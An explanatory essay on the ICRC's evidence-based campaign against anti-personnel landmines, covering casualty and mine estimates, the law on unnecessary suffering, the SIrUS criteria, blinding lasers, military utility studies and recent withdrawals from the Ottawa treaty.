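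As a first step, some participants favoured banning mines that metal detectors cannot find or that have no mechanism to destroy themselves after a set time. Such mechanisms already existed, but about 10% of them failed, so an army that scattered 10,000 self-destructing mines could expect to leave about 1,000 behind.

The participants also discussed the weaknesses of the 1980 protocol on mines. It formally applied only to wars between states, but everyone at Montreux agreed that civil wars caused most of the suffering. It required armies to record the position of "pre-planned" minefields but did not define the term.

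The ICRC sent the full report to all governments in August 1993. It included the surgeons' evidence alongside chapters on the arms trade, mine clearance and the law, so officials who read it could see what a change in policy would involve. The symposium did not call for a ban, but the ICRC did ten months later.

### The global estimates

Much of the publicity about mines used world totals, which were far less reliable than the hospital data. The Montreux summary put the number of mines in the world at well over 100 million and possibly more than 200 million. The experts had calculated this from production, since 5 to 10 million mines a year for 25 years would total 125 to 250 million. But that total includes mines in army stores and mines that had already exploded. Coupland and Russbach then gave a very similar range, 100 to 200 million, as the number of active mines in the ground. The UN's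 demining expert, Patrick Blagden, also estimated more than 200 million.

Casualty figures were no firmer. The Montreux reports put deaths at 800 a month. *Basic Facts*, an ICRC fact sheet by Doswald-Beck, Herby and Dorais-Slakmon (1995), put the number of people killed or maimed by mines at 1,000 to 2,000 a month, or up to 24,000 a year. It described most of them as civilians, although the ICRC's own database did not show this.

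In November 1997, just before governments signed the Ottawa treaty, Giannou listed as one of the "fictions" about landmines the claim that more than 100 million were buried. He wrote that nobody knew the number and that it mattered little, because farmers cannot use a field they know is mined, whether it contains ten mines or ten thousand.

Landmine Monitor's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999) describes a village in Mozambique that about 10,000 people had abandoned because they believed it was mined. Deminers searched it for three months and found four mines.

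Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's research project, had little reason to understate the problem, but it acknowledged that early guesses in official documents had been repeated until they were accepted as fact. By then the US State Department had lowered its estimate of mines in the ground, after new studies of 12 heavily affected countries. Two of the largest national estimates had also fallen sharply. In Egypt, someone had apparently counted every kind of leftover munition as a mine.

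| | Earlier estimate | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mines in the ground worldwide | 80–110 million | 60–70 million (1998) |
| Mines in Kuwait after the Gulf War | 7 million | 1.7 million |
| Mines in Egypt | 23 million | about 2 million |
| New casualties a year | 26,000 | 15,000–20,000 (2001) |

The forecasts for clearance were also too pessimistic. At Montreux, experts had calculated that Afghanistan would need 4,300 years to clear its mines. Between 1990 and 1999, deminers cleared about 145 square kilometres there, and a survey put the mined area at about 860 square kilometres. At that pace, the work would take around 50 years.

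The casualty figures in the last row of the table come from Landmine Monitor's *Landmine/UXO Casualties* (2001), which called the change an encouraging decline. Some of the decline was probably real, since recorded casualties fell in Cambodia, Croatia and several other places. But nobody had ever counted 26,000 victims in a year, so the size of the fall is unknown. The researchers had identified only about 8,000 casualties for 2000 and estimated the rest. In Afghanistan, for example, agencies recorded 88 a month, while the country's mine action programme thought the true number was between 150 and 300.

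Casualties are now counted more carefully. The ICRC cites Landmine Monitor's total of almost 6,300 people killed or injured in 2024, 90% of them civilians. That total includes casualties of other explosives left over from war, so it cannot be compared directly with the ICRC's hospital figures.

The lower estimates did not lead governments to drop the subject. *Inderfurth Puts Number of Landmines at 60-70 Million* (1998) quotes Karl Inderfurth, the US special representative for demining, calling the new world total "still staggering, but clearly more manageable". But the ICRC was lucky that the inflated totals came mostly from others and that its own campaign coordinator had publicly corrected them.

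### Why officials took the surgeons seriously

The hospital data had a different standing because Coupland and his colleagues collected it to run their hospitals, not for a campaign. They began publishing on mine injuries several years before the ICRC called for a ban. Their articles gave patient numbers and described the wounds in terms that other surgeons could check against their own cases.

The ICRC made videos and handbooks on how to treat mine wounds, and many armies' medical services used them for training. When a defence ministry asked its own medical staff about the ICRC's claims, it was therefore often asking people who had learned from the ICRC's surgeons. Officials might still doubt the ICRC's conclusion, but they would have had trouble finding a doctor who disputed its account of the injuries.

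Direct evidence of what officials thought is limited. *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, a much later clinical study, describes Coupland and Korver's article as an important basis of the campaign that led to the Ottawa treaty. This retrospective opinion from doctors does not establish that the article changed any government's mind.

The responses at the time suggest that the data settled whether mines were a serious humanitarian problem, but not whether to ban them. The officers whom the ICRC consulted in January 1994 acknowledged an enormous humanitarian problem but maintained that mines were a necessary weapon. In July 1995 Cyrus Vance, who led the US delegation at a UN meeting on mine clearance, still called an outright ban impossible. By then few officials denied that mines were maiming large numbers of civilians, but they disagreed about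 whether to ban mines or improve the rules on how armies used them.

Better rules might have protected farmers and children, but they would not have helped soldiers who lost legs. Coupland complained in 1997 that the emphasis on civilians had drawn attention away from soldiers, whom the rule against unnecessary suffering is meant to protect.

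## Testing a weapon against the law

Soldiers may lawfully kill and maim enemy soldiers in war, so the ICRC cannot show that a weapon is unlawful just by describing what it does to them. Its lawyers have to show that the weapon breaks the rules against unnecessary suffering or indiscriminate weapons, or that a treaty already bans it. If governments reject all of these arguments, the ICRC can still ask them to write a new ban.

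### The reasoning of 1868

The rule against unnecessary suffering goes back to the Russian army's exploding bullets, as Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey recount in *New wars, new weapons?* (2002). In 1863 the army introduced a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface. A version from 1867 also exploded in soft material, such as the human body. The Tsar saw the danger to troops and invited other states to a military commission in St Petersburg.

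The preamble to the commission's Declaration bases the ban on the principle that states may aim only to weaken the enemy's forces. By this principle, weapons that do more than disable soldiers go beyond that aim and are therefore contrary to the laws of humanity. In *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, Meyrowitz remarks that a text written by a military commission can hardly be called idealistic.

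In 1899 governments turned this reasoning into a general rule in the Hague Regulations on land warfare. Article 35 of Protocol I repeats it as a "basic rule" and extends it from weapons to methods of warfare. The rule's original French term, *maux superflus*, covers needless deaths as well as suffering, and Meyrowitz complains that the older English translations lost this meaning. The English version of 1907 also prohibited weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which implied that the designer's intention mattered. Protocol I says "of a nature to cause", so a lawyer has to prove only what the weapon does.

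The rule still requires comparing harm with military need. In its nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice described unnecessary suffering as harm greater than what is unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives. A surgeon can measure the harm but usually cannot say whether it was avoidable, because that depends on what the weapon achieves and whether a less harmful one would do the same job. Armies have most of that information.

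### Who reviews a new weapon

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to review weapons, starting while they are still studying or developing them. The requirement applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that make them. Reviewers check whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon, then test it against customary law and the general rules. They may find that the state can use the weapon freely, only in some circumstances, or not at all.

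One state's finding does not bind any other. *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (McClelland, 2003) reports that some delegates negotiating Protocol I in the 1970s wanted an international committee to judge weapons. Article 36 instead left the judgement to each state.

McClelland reviewed all of the British Army's land equipment as an Army lawyer. He argues that lawyers must advise at every point where officials decide whether to continue with a weapon, from the first concept to manufacture, because officials may not properly consider advice that comes at other times. A weapon that another army has used for years still counts as new to a state that has just bought it. An upgrade needs a fresh review if it changes what the weapon can do, but not if it only makes the weapon lighter to carry. *Keeping up with conflict*, in The Strategist, notes that the ICRC also regards the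 duty to review weapons as continuing.

Sweden set up the first independent review body in 1974, after criticism of weapons used in the Vietnam War. Its lawyers, officers, doctors and arms specialists decide by consensus and can alert the government to problems, but they cannot stop production. The United States has not joined Protocol I, but individual military lawyers still review its weapons. In 2002 Daoust and colleagues named only nine countries with review procedures. Their list omitted Britain, where McClelland worked, so the true number was a little higher.

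These reviews are normally internal documents, and the ICRC has no right to see them. A defence ministry that concludes its own weapon is lawful therefore rarely has to defend that conclusion outside the government. The ICRC influences reviews mainly by explaining how states should carry them out and what the law requires.

### Writing down what the law is

The ICRC publishes commentaries interpreting the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols. Article 36, for example, does not say how a state should review a weapon, but the ICRC's 1987 commentary infers a duty to set up a procedure. These interpretations are not binding, but McClelland, who worked for an army, still relied on the commentary to explain which weapons count as new.

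At a Red Cross conference in 1995, governments asked the ICRC to study customary law. Researchers in nearly 50 countries collected material, and they had to look for both a general practice among states and a belief that the law requires it. The study, published in 2005, listed 161 rules, which matter most for states that have not joined the treaties.

The list included bans on blinding lasers and on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode inside the body. For landmines, it included only a duty to take particular care to limit their indiscriminate effects. The ICRC had by then opposed mines for more than ten years, so the missing ban is some evidence that its lawyers did not simply write their own wishes into the law.

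In November 2006 the US government sent the ICRC a long criticism of the study's method. The letter came from John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel. They argued that:

- the evidence of what states did was often too thin to support the rules;
- the study relied too much on documents such as military manuals and too little on what armies do in operations;
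- it gave too much weight to statements by campaign groups and by the ICRC itself;
- it paid too little attention to the states with the most experience of the subject;
- it treated instructions in manuals as proof that states felt legally bound, although a state may adopt an instruction as a matter of policy.

They examined four rules in detail, including the one on exploding bullets. On that rule, they said the study had overlooked how armies had used such ammunition since 1868.

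Jean-Marie Henckaerts, one of the study's two editors, replied that the researchers had examined operations as well as documents, that manuals matter because soldiers train and fight by them, and that no rule depended on the views of campaign groups. His point about manuals is reasonable, since battlefield conduct alone would be a poor guide. An army that shoots prisoners is breaking a rule, not proving that none exists. But the US objection about policy is serious. A manual may forbid something that its government still thinks lawful, and readers cannot tell from the instruction alone whether this is the case.

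The disagreement made the more specific rules less useful to the ICRC in arguments with the United States, because American officials could say they had already rejected the method behind them. It did not affect the two general weapons rules, which the United States accepts.

### The SIrUS project

While the lawyers were beginning that study, Robin Coupland, the ICRC surgeon who had analysed its mine patients, was trying to make the rule on unnecessary suffering measurable. In *The Effect of Weapons*, Coupland (1996) noted that supporters of a mine ban had been unable to prove that mines broke the rule. He added that governments had banned earlier weapons because they found them horrific, without any objective analysis of suffering.

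Coupland first proposed nine tests. After an ICRC symposium in March 1996, a group of specialists in weapons, medicine, law and communications reduced them to four criteria. They called the work the SIrUS project, after "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The ICRC published the result in September 1997, and a medical journal later published an excerpt as Coupland's *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"*.

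The group wanted reviewers to look at a weapon's effects before its technology. Governments had banned dum-dum bullets in 1899 because their exposed lead tips expanded in the body and made large wounds. A manufacturer could still produce similar wounds with a legal bullet by making it fly faster, whereas a rule about wounds would cover both bullets.

The criteria count only the effects that follow from a weapon's design. A buried mine destroys the foot that steps on it because of its design. The person who lays the mine influences whose foot that is, and the project left that matter to the rules that protect civilians.

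The group used the ICRC's records of 26,636 wounded people and figures from military medical journals to find out what conventional weapons do. It defined these as weapons that injure with explosions or with projectiles such as bullets and fragments. According to armies' own records, such weapons had killed between 18% and 22% of casualties in the field since the Second World War.

The group also used the Red Cross wound classification, which sorts wounds by size. Grade 1 wounds are small, grade 2 wounds include a typical hit from a modern assault rifle, and grade 3 wounds are larger. Among 8,295 patients, 8.3% of those hit by fragments and 9.9% of those hit by bullets had a grade 3 wound.

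The criteria describe effects beyond this baseline, and meeting any one would be enough. The table applies the criteria to a buried blast mine.

| Criterion | What the weapon must do | Buried blast mine | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cause a specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | Destroys the foot or leg that steps on it | Yes |
| 2 | Kill more than 25% of casualties in the field, or more than 5% of those in hospital | 55 of 890 patients with amputations died in hospital (6.2%) | Yes, narrowly |
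| 3 | Cause grade 3 wounds | A torn-off foot or leg is a grade 3 wound | Yes |
| 4 | Cause effects that have no recognised and proven treatment | Surgeons can amputate and remove dead tissue | No |

The results for criteria 1 and 3 follow from how the mine works, but the result for criterion 2 is weak. If the hospitals' 890 patients were a sample of all such victims, the true death rate could be between just under 5% and about 8%. Among the 3,028 patients injured by any kind of mine, the death rate was 4.0%, the same as for fragments.

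The 5% threshold was also new. Coupland's 1996 article had set it at 7% and did not count hospital deaths among the tests that mines failed. The death rate for amputees was almost the same in both years, so the mine met the criterion in 1997 because the threshold was lower. This does not change the overall result, since criterion 1 alone would be enough.

Criterion 3 was loosely worded. Read literally, it would also cover rifles, which cause grade 3 wounds in about one patient in ten. The group evidently meant weapons that cause such wounds more often, and Coupland's earlier version had set the threshold at more than 10%.

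The criteria fitted weapons that governments had already banned. The group judged that exploding bullets met criteria 2 and 3, blinding lasers met 1 and 4, and chemical and biological weapons met at least criterion 1. This is only modest support for the criteria, because the experts who set them knew which weapons were already illegal. They had also left buried mines out of their definition of conventional effects, so mines were bound to look exceptional.

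Many doctors supported the project. In October 1998 the World Medical Association asked its members to endorse the criteria, and by the following April 13 national medical associations and 16 other medical institutions had done so. The association's position was that no weapon is medically acceptable, but that doctors can help control the worst ones. On that view, endorsing a list of excessive injuries did not mean accepting all the others, though some doctors might have felt that it did.

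### The sniper's rifle

W. Hays Parks, a senior lawyer for the US Army and one of the project's main critics, argued that the criteria would outlaw a good sniper's rifle. Criterion 2 sets a 25% limit on deaths in the field, and a skilled sniper kills far more than a quarter of the people he hits.

In the 1997 document, Coupland answered this by counting a sniper's aim at someone's head as a matter of use, which the criteria ignore. The reply works for an ordinary rifle, which kills about a quarter of the people it hits when all kinds of soldiers use it. It works less well for a rifle built for precision, because accuracy is part of the design.

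An exception in the document causes a bigger problem. Weapons that destroy tanks often kill a large share of the crew, so criterion 2 appears to apply to them. The group said that reviewers should not apply it to these weapons because armies need them. But if military need can exempt an anti-tank missile, it might also exempt a sniper's rifle or a mine, and reviewers cannot use wound statistics to decide which weapons should be exempt.

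Other experts called the data unrepresentative. ICRC hospitals treated people from wars in a few poor countries, and most of the bullet wounds they treated came from Kalashnikov rifles. Probably fewer than a tenth of the wounded reached these hospitals. Soldiers with body armour and fast evacuation would have different injuries and survive more of them.

Coupland had a good answer to the criticism of the death rates. Armies reported that between 2.5% and 4.5% of casualties died after reaching medical care, and the ICRC's figures for bullets and fragments were close to that. He also argued that ICRC hospitals often gave better treatment than patients could otherwise expect in war zones. His answer to the criticism of wound sizes was weaker, since the 10% line came from the ICRC's own patients.

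In 1999 the ICRC made a new proposal to governments, under which medical findings would prompt a legal judgement but no longer decide it. A state that found one of the listed effects would weigh it against the weapon's military usefulness and ask whether another lawful weapon could do the job.

### What governments rejected in 2001

The ICRC presented the revised idea to government experts at Jongny-sur-Vevey, Switzerland, on 29–31 January 2001. Participants came from at least 20 states, including China, Russia, Israel, Britain and the United States, according to *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001).

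The ICRC's summary report recorded that the experts did not broadly accept the specific proposals. McClelland writes that some criticised the wound classification, but that a legal problem caused the most unease. The criteria left out the military need for a weapon, he argues, and so supplied "only half the equation". This criticism is fair for the 1997 version but less fair for the 1999 version, which asked states to weigh military usefulness. Governments may also have disliked having to justify a weapon whenever it crossed a line that doctors had drawn, though this reason does not appear in the published accounts.

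The experts did agree that states should carry out Article 36 reviews and involve several disciplines in them. They wanted reviews to be especially rigorous when a weapon injures by some means other than explosives, projectiles or burns and causes unfamiliar effects. This came close to the project's finding that such weapons differ fundamentally from ordinary ones. Governments accepted that the difference justified a stricter review, but not that it made a weapon unlawful.

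The ICRC then focused on the reviews themselves. Its *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* reports that the parties to the CCW mentioned legal reviews in the final declaration of their December 2001 conference. Two years later, parties to the Geneva Conventions promised to subject all new weapons to "rigorous and multidisciplinary review". The ICRC wrote *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) to help them do this, and obtained comments on it from government experts in ten countries.

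This work kept some of Coupland's questions but not the thresholds. In 2002 Daoust and colleagues, including Coupland, advised reviewers to consider a weapon's likely death rate and the types of injury and disability it would cause. The ICRC still works with armies on reviews. In April 2026 it brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss how to review weapons that many separate developers design and modify, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), an announcement from the Harvard research programme HLS PILAC.

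### Blinding lasers

The ICRC had already succeeded against blinding lasers, which met two of the SIrUS criteria. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC held expert meetings on it between 1989 and 1991. By then, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and some were developing lasers to attack people's eyes.

The eye is especially vulnerable to lasers because its lens focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. A strong enough pulse burns the retina or makes it bleed. Eye specialists told the ICRC that even the best hospitals had no effective treatment. The injury would therefore be permanent, and it would be the weapon's intended result.

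Some people argued that blinding enemy soldiers was kinder than killing them. The ICRC replied that this was the wrong comparison, because rifles and shells do not kill most of the people they hit and many survivors recover, whereas the laser would blind its victims for life. It also pointed to the psychological shock of sudden blindness and the effect on a society whose soldiers came home blind.

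By 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable blinding laser for sale, and the US military was developing rifle-mounted lasers. That September the US Defense Department announced that it would not use lasers specifically designed to blind permanently. In October the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol prohibiting such weapons. Some had already been produced, but no army had used them as a regular weapon of war.

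The ICRC wanted governments to prohibit deliberate blinding by lasers as a method of warfare, but they agreed only to ban the use and transfer of one type of laser weapon. The protocol does not cover blindness caused incidentally by lasers that armies use for other purposes, such as measuring distances. It also covers only "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, so it does not ban lasers designed to blind only soldiers looking through binoculars or gunsights.

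Coupland pointed out a few months later that governments had not agreed that blinding someone with a laser caused unnecessary suffering. They could ban the weapon without settling that question, each for its own reasons and without accepting a principle that might later apply to something else in its arsenal. Under the SIrUS project, by contrast, governments would first accept a general test and then apply it to every weapon, including some they relied on and others they had not yet invented.

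Blinding lasers were also easier to give up. Few armies had them, none depended on them, and the ban exempted the lasers that armies did use. The medical case against them was permanent, untreatable blindness, which everyone could understand without a database or percentage. With SIrUS, officials could argue about whose patients the ICRC had counted and why the limit was 5% and not 7%.

The contrast does not prove that medical evidence matters only when the stakes are low. Governments banned anti-personnel mines in September 1997, the same month the ICRC published the SIrUS criteria, even though most armies owned such mines. By then, governments had spent several years arguing about whether they could do without them.

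## Answering the military argument for landmines

The ICRC's surgeons could show a defence minister what mines did to people, but not what the army would lose by giving up mines. Both the rule against unnecessary suffering and the politics of a ban depended on the size of that military loss, so the ICRC consulted military officers.

### What the engineers said in 1994

The ICRC brought military experts together in Geneva from 10 to 12 January 1994. Most were career army engineers, whose branch lays and breaches minefields. During the meeting they wrote up their conclusions in *Symposium d'experts militaires sur l'utilité militaire des mines antipersonnel*.

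The experts described mines as a way of reshaping the ground. A minefield delays attackers and steers them towards places where artillery can hit them. Anti-personnel mines keep enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines by hand, and they wound and frighten infantry. They also work in any weather and, according to the experts, need no maintenance once in place.

The experts then scored seven possible substitutes. Barbed wire, ditches and flooding got full marks for delaying, channelling and disrupting an enemy, but none for causing casualties. Ground fire could serve all four purposes, but it was expensive, depended on visibility and left unexploded shells behind. Improvised explosives came closest to replacing mines, and the experts predicted that soldiers would make them if they had no mines.

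They concluded that there was no viable substitute for landmines. To reduce the harm mines cause after a war, they recommended self-destruct mechanisms for all mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or vehicles, and wanted future mines to be detectable. But they insisted on keeping long-lived, hand-laid mines for borders and sensitive sites.

This was a clear account of what armies taught but weaker evidence of what mines had achieved, because the experts cited experience, studies and simulations without naming a battle or a study. The ICRC called for a ban the following month, against the view of the officers it had just consulted.

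### Twenty-six conflicts

The ICRC then commissioned a study of how mines had performed in real wars and published it in 1996 as *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* Its main author was Patrick Blagden, the UN demining expert and a retired British brigadier with a career in combat engineering and weapons research.

Blagden used only public sources. The historian Geoffrey Best searched major military libraries in late 1995, and Blagden added notes from his own visits to mined countries and accounts from other officers. Military historians had paid very little attention to anti-personnel mines. The survey covers 26 conflicts, from the North African campaign of 1942 to the border war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995.

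Blagden wanted to know whether armies had fenced, marked and mapped their minefields, as their own rules required, and whether the mines had served a military purpose. He found few cases of mines laid by the rules, and no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome.

The wars between India and Pakistan in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971 were the main exception to the pattern of armies breaking the rules on mines. Both armies mapped their minefields, handed over the maps and cleared the mines soon afterwards, partly because most of the mines were in farmland. Civilian casualties were reportedly close to nil. But these were short, fairly static wars between disciplined armies, and the mines made only a marginal difference to the result. They suggest that armies obey the rules on mines mainly when they do not depend much on the mines.

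In a longer war, Rhodesian forces began mining the borders with Zambia and Mozambique in 1974 to keep guerrillas out. The first belts were 25 metres wide, and infiltrators with shovels got through them in about two hours. Engineers widened the belts to 300 metres and later to 2 kilometres, but guerrillas still crossed. Troops gave up watching one 359-kilometre minefield after a few months because they could not cover its whole length. Police reservists added booby traps, and each engineer squadron developed its own methods, so one squadron could not safely enter another's minefield. Zimbabwe inherited more than 1.5 million mines at independence in 1980. By the study's figures, they have since killed more than 66 people and maimed about 400.

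Iraqi troops laid broad belts of mines in Kuwait before the 1991 Gulf War. Blagden's figure of 9 million mines was probably far too high, but his argument does not depend on it. The US-led Coalition bypassed most of the minefields and cut through others with tank-mounted ploughs and explosive hoses. The US 1st Infantry Division expected to take 18 hours to break through and took two. The mines killed or injured few Coalition soldiers, if any.

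Kuwait is good evidence that mines do little against a rich, well-equipped attacker that controls the air, but weaker evidence of how they perform against one that has lost most of its armoured vehicles and sends men forward on foot.

Some armies had already decided against mines on practical grounds. In 1988 South African engineers talked their commanders out of a 30-kilometre minefield in northern Namibia. It would have taken months to lay, and an enemy could have driven round it in about half an hour. South Africa also guarded a border with sensors and explosive charges mounted on six-metre posts. A soldier fired the charges after checking what had set off the alarm. Blagden preferred this kind of system because a person decided whether to fire.

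### Eight officers, then fifty-five

On 12 and 13 February 1996, eight serving and retired officers met in Geneva to review the study. They unanimously agreed that the harm done by anti-personnel mines far outweighed their limited military use, and that governments should urgently ban them. They also rejected the engineers' claim that anti-personnel mines protect anti-tank mines. Modern armies clear lanes through minefields with ploughs, rollers and explosives, and the officers found few historical examples in which anti-personnel mines had made this harder.

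The two meetings reached opposite conclusions partly because the engineers had started from doctrine and the 1996 group from past wars. The ICRC had also brought together different people.

The group's unanimity is weak evidence of what armed forces in general believed. Blagden was one of its eight members, so he approved his own conclusions. Three others came from Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland, whose governments had already renounced anti-personnel mines or suspended their use. The accounts of the Indian, Philippine, South African and Zimbabwean experience relied heavily on officers who then endorsed the findings at the meeting. No one came from the United States, Russia or China.

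By August 1997 another 47 officers had added their names, bringing the total to 55 from 19 countries. They included Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the Gulf War. But most had retired, 19 of the 47 came from Peru or Slovenia, and a few were military lawyers or doctors.

All of them signed in a personal capacity, which let them disagree with their defence ministries but committed no army to anything. In July 1997 officers from India and Pakistan signed a similar declaration at an ICRC seminar in Manila, but neither country has joined the Ottawa treaty. The 1996 officers had written that border minefields "have not proved successful in preventing infiltration", while the wider group in Manila wrote more cautiously that the minefields had not always been successful. Participants from China and South Korea did not sign, and favoured a step-by-step approach.

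### Was Blagden asking the right question?

Blagden looked for a campaign that anti-personnel mines had won, but the engineers had claimed only that mines delay an enemy and make other weapons more effective. That is a smaller claim and harder to refute. By Blagden's own account, minefields slowed the battles in North Africa, and UN troops in Korea thought mines vital to their defensive positions. Hardly any single piece of equipment decides a war, so other useful equipment, such as barbed wire, would also fail Blagden's test.

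Blagden quoted two other sources that address the engineers' argument more directly. Sir Hugh Beach, a British general who had helped to clear mines in Europe in 1944, told Parliament in 1995 that anti-personnel mines made anti-tank minefields slightly more useful, but not by enough to justify the suffering. In 1994 the Institute for Defense Analyses, working for the Pentagon, found that anti-personnel mines were much less useful than anti-tank mines, and would be highly useful only if attackers got close to the defenders, assaulted on foot and moved separately from their vehicles. The Pentagon had no reason to want a result that helped the ICRC, so this is probably the best evidence in Blagden's study.

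The study had gaps because the ICRC had no access to classified military records. The ICRC asked readers to send case studies that contradicted the text. The study also shows signs of haste, since it dates both the Falklands War and the Gulf War a year late.

Blagden wrote that none of the armies in Vietnam, including Australia's, kept full records of their minefields. Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, replied in May 1996 that Australian engineers had scrupulously fenced, marked and recorded their minefields and had cleared them before leaving. The ICRC printed his letter in the study.

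McLachlan may have been right about the records, but good records did not make the mines safe for his own army. Between 1967 and 1971, one type of mine killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250 in connection with an 11-kilometre minefield that Australian troops had laid in Phuoc Tuy province. That was about a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war, according to Tollefsen and Evans, two ICRC officials writing in 2025.

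The US Army disagreed, claiming in a 1995 briefing that anti-personnel mines saved American lives and citing both world wars, Korea and the Gulf. The briefing left out Vietnam, where American forces had lost many men to mines, many of which were probably American-made.

### The review in Nairobi

Eight years later, ten officers from eight countries met during the Ottawa treaty's first review conference and reviewed the study. In their *Report on observations and conclusions from a review of the ICRC study* (2004), they endorsed all the study's conclusions and called the mine as obsolete as the sword, the pike and the horse. Like the earlier group, they signed in a personal capacity. At least two had already signed one of the earlier declarations.

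The officers did add some evidence. Jordan, for example, had suffered many casualties while maintaining its own minefields, and Coalition commanders in the Gulf War had told their troops to avoid areas where Coalition aircraft had scattered mines. The officers also acknowledged newer studies in which anti-personnel mines had a role, though one that armies could fill with other weapons or by using existing weapons differently.

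One of the ten officers' arguments is less convincing now. The officers, two of whom were Ukrainian, noted that none of the treaty's 144 parties was known to be giving priority to developing alternatives to landmines, and inferred that armies no longer needed any. But most armies that did not expect an invasion had little reason to look for a replacement.

### Leaving the treaties

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia. In March 2025 the Baltic and Polish defence ministers had said that their forces needed the freedom to use any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern border.

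Ukraine joined the treaty in 2006 and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. President Volodymyr Zelensky argued that Russia had never joined and used mines freely. He also argued that defenders often had no substitute for mines, as the engineers had claimed in 1994.

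Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, also citing the threat from Russia. It was the first state to leave. Cluster munitions raise a different military question because they are fired at targets, while landmines are left in place until something sets them off. But the political reasoning was the same, since Lithuania did not want to give up a weapon that its most likely enemy kept.

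The ICRC's fullest reply on mines came from Tollefsen, who heads its work on weapon contamination, and Evans, who heads its unit for relations with armed forces and other armed groups. In November 2025 they argued that technology had further weakened the case for mines since the 1990s. Commanders can now watch ground with drones and sensors, and use precision weapons to hit whoever crosses it. Machines and explosive charges clear lanes through minefields faster. The marshes along many borders already slow an attacker, and mines can drift or fail in snow and floods.

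They also rejected "smart" mines that destroy or disable themselves. The engineers of 1994 had expected modern electronic fuses to fail at most once in a thousand times. In Kuwait, a clearance contractor reported about 1,700 American mines that had not self-destructed on time. Blagden did not know how many the Coalition had dropped, so the count does not give a failure rate. But Tollefsen and Evans cite a US government review that found many more failures in the field than tests had predicted. A farmer cannot tell a dead mine from a live one, so deminers still have to search the whole area.

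Their cost comparison is less convincing. They compare an American artillery shell that scatters mines, at about $13,500 in today's money, with a commercial surveillance system at about $2,000. They admit the two are not directly comparable. A camera stops nobody unless someone is ready to shoot, and the shell is among the more expensive ways of laying mines.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

In the summer of 2023, deep Russian minefields covered by artillery and drones helped stop a Ukrainian offensive in the south. But those minefields also contained anti-tank mines, which the Ottawa treaty does not ban, so the offensive's failure does not show how much the anti-personnel mines added.

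Tollefsen and Evans cite analyses by the Russian defence ministry and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment of the first 1,000 days of the war, and found no significant evidence in them that anti-personnel mines had brought a measurable advantage. They also note that reports rarely separate anti-personnel mines from other mines. This weakens the finding, because a real advantage might not appear in reports that don't measure the effect of anti-personnel mines separately. Blagden had met the same problem in histories of the Second World War.

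The better argument from Ukraine is that drones can do much of what a minefield does, and their operators can move to another sector the same day. By some estimates, drones cause up to 80% of troop casualties there. But drones need operators, and fog and jamming can stop them. Mines have none of these limitations, as the engineers pointed out in 1994. Russia has also relied heavily on small groups of infantry advancing on foot, and the Pentagon's analysts thought anti-personnel mines would be most useful in a similar situation. The military question is therefore more open than Tollefsen and Evans allow.

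The withdrawals show a limit to the ICRC's authority. The five governments could give more weight to their own generals than to the officers who had signed the ICRC's study, without disputing the surgeons' findings. The ICRC's authority on military questions came from those officers. It helped a government that wanted to give up mines answer its own army's objections, but it could not bind a government whose army had changed its mind.

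Military findings also go out of date as weapons and enemies change. The 2025 reply came from two ICRC officials, without the backing of a panel of commanders. They urged governments to carry out their own rigorous and transparent studies, which leaves the decision with the same defence ministries that the ICRC was trying to persuade in 1994.

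## From a public position to a treaty

The ICRC called for a ban on anti-personnel mines in February 1994, but only governments could adopt one. They first tried to do so through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus. At the review conference that closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996, the parties tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them, although more than 40 states already wanted a ban.

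The revised protocol also had a gap in its definition of an anti-personnel mine, which covered only weapons "primarily designed" to explode when a person approached or touched them. The ICRC had objected that "primarily" weakened the definition because a manufacturer could claim some other main purpose for a weapon that was plainly an anti-personnel mine.

### A challenge outside the CCW

Canada invited governments that supported a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty attended as full participants and 24 as observers. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, asked them all to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. According to Maslen and Herby, this surprised the governments in the room. The ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, was there and supported the idea at once, as did the UN Secretary-General and the ICBL. In a speech published by the Acronym Institute,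 a disarmament research group, Axworthy later admitted that he had been unsure of the result.

By backing Axworthy, the ICRC accepted that some major military powers would probably stay out. Governments that disliked his plan could point to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, as an alternative. But its roughly 50 members also decided by consensus, according to Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*.

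Sommaruga defended the choice at a conference in Brussels the following June, arguing that consensus often produces only the weakest rule that every state will accept (Sommaruga, 1997, *International Conference for the Total Prohibition of Anti-personnel Mines*). Governments had negotiated the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols without requiring consensus. He also thought that clear, absolute rules were easier to promote and obey than complicated ones, even if some states rejected them at first. His examples were the bans on exploding and expanding bullets and on chemical and biological weapons, which had since become customary law.

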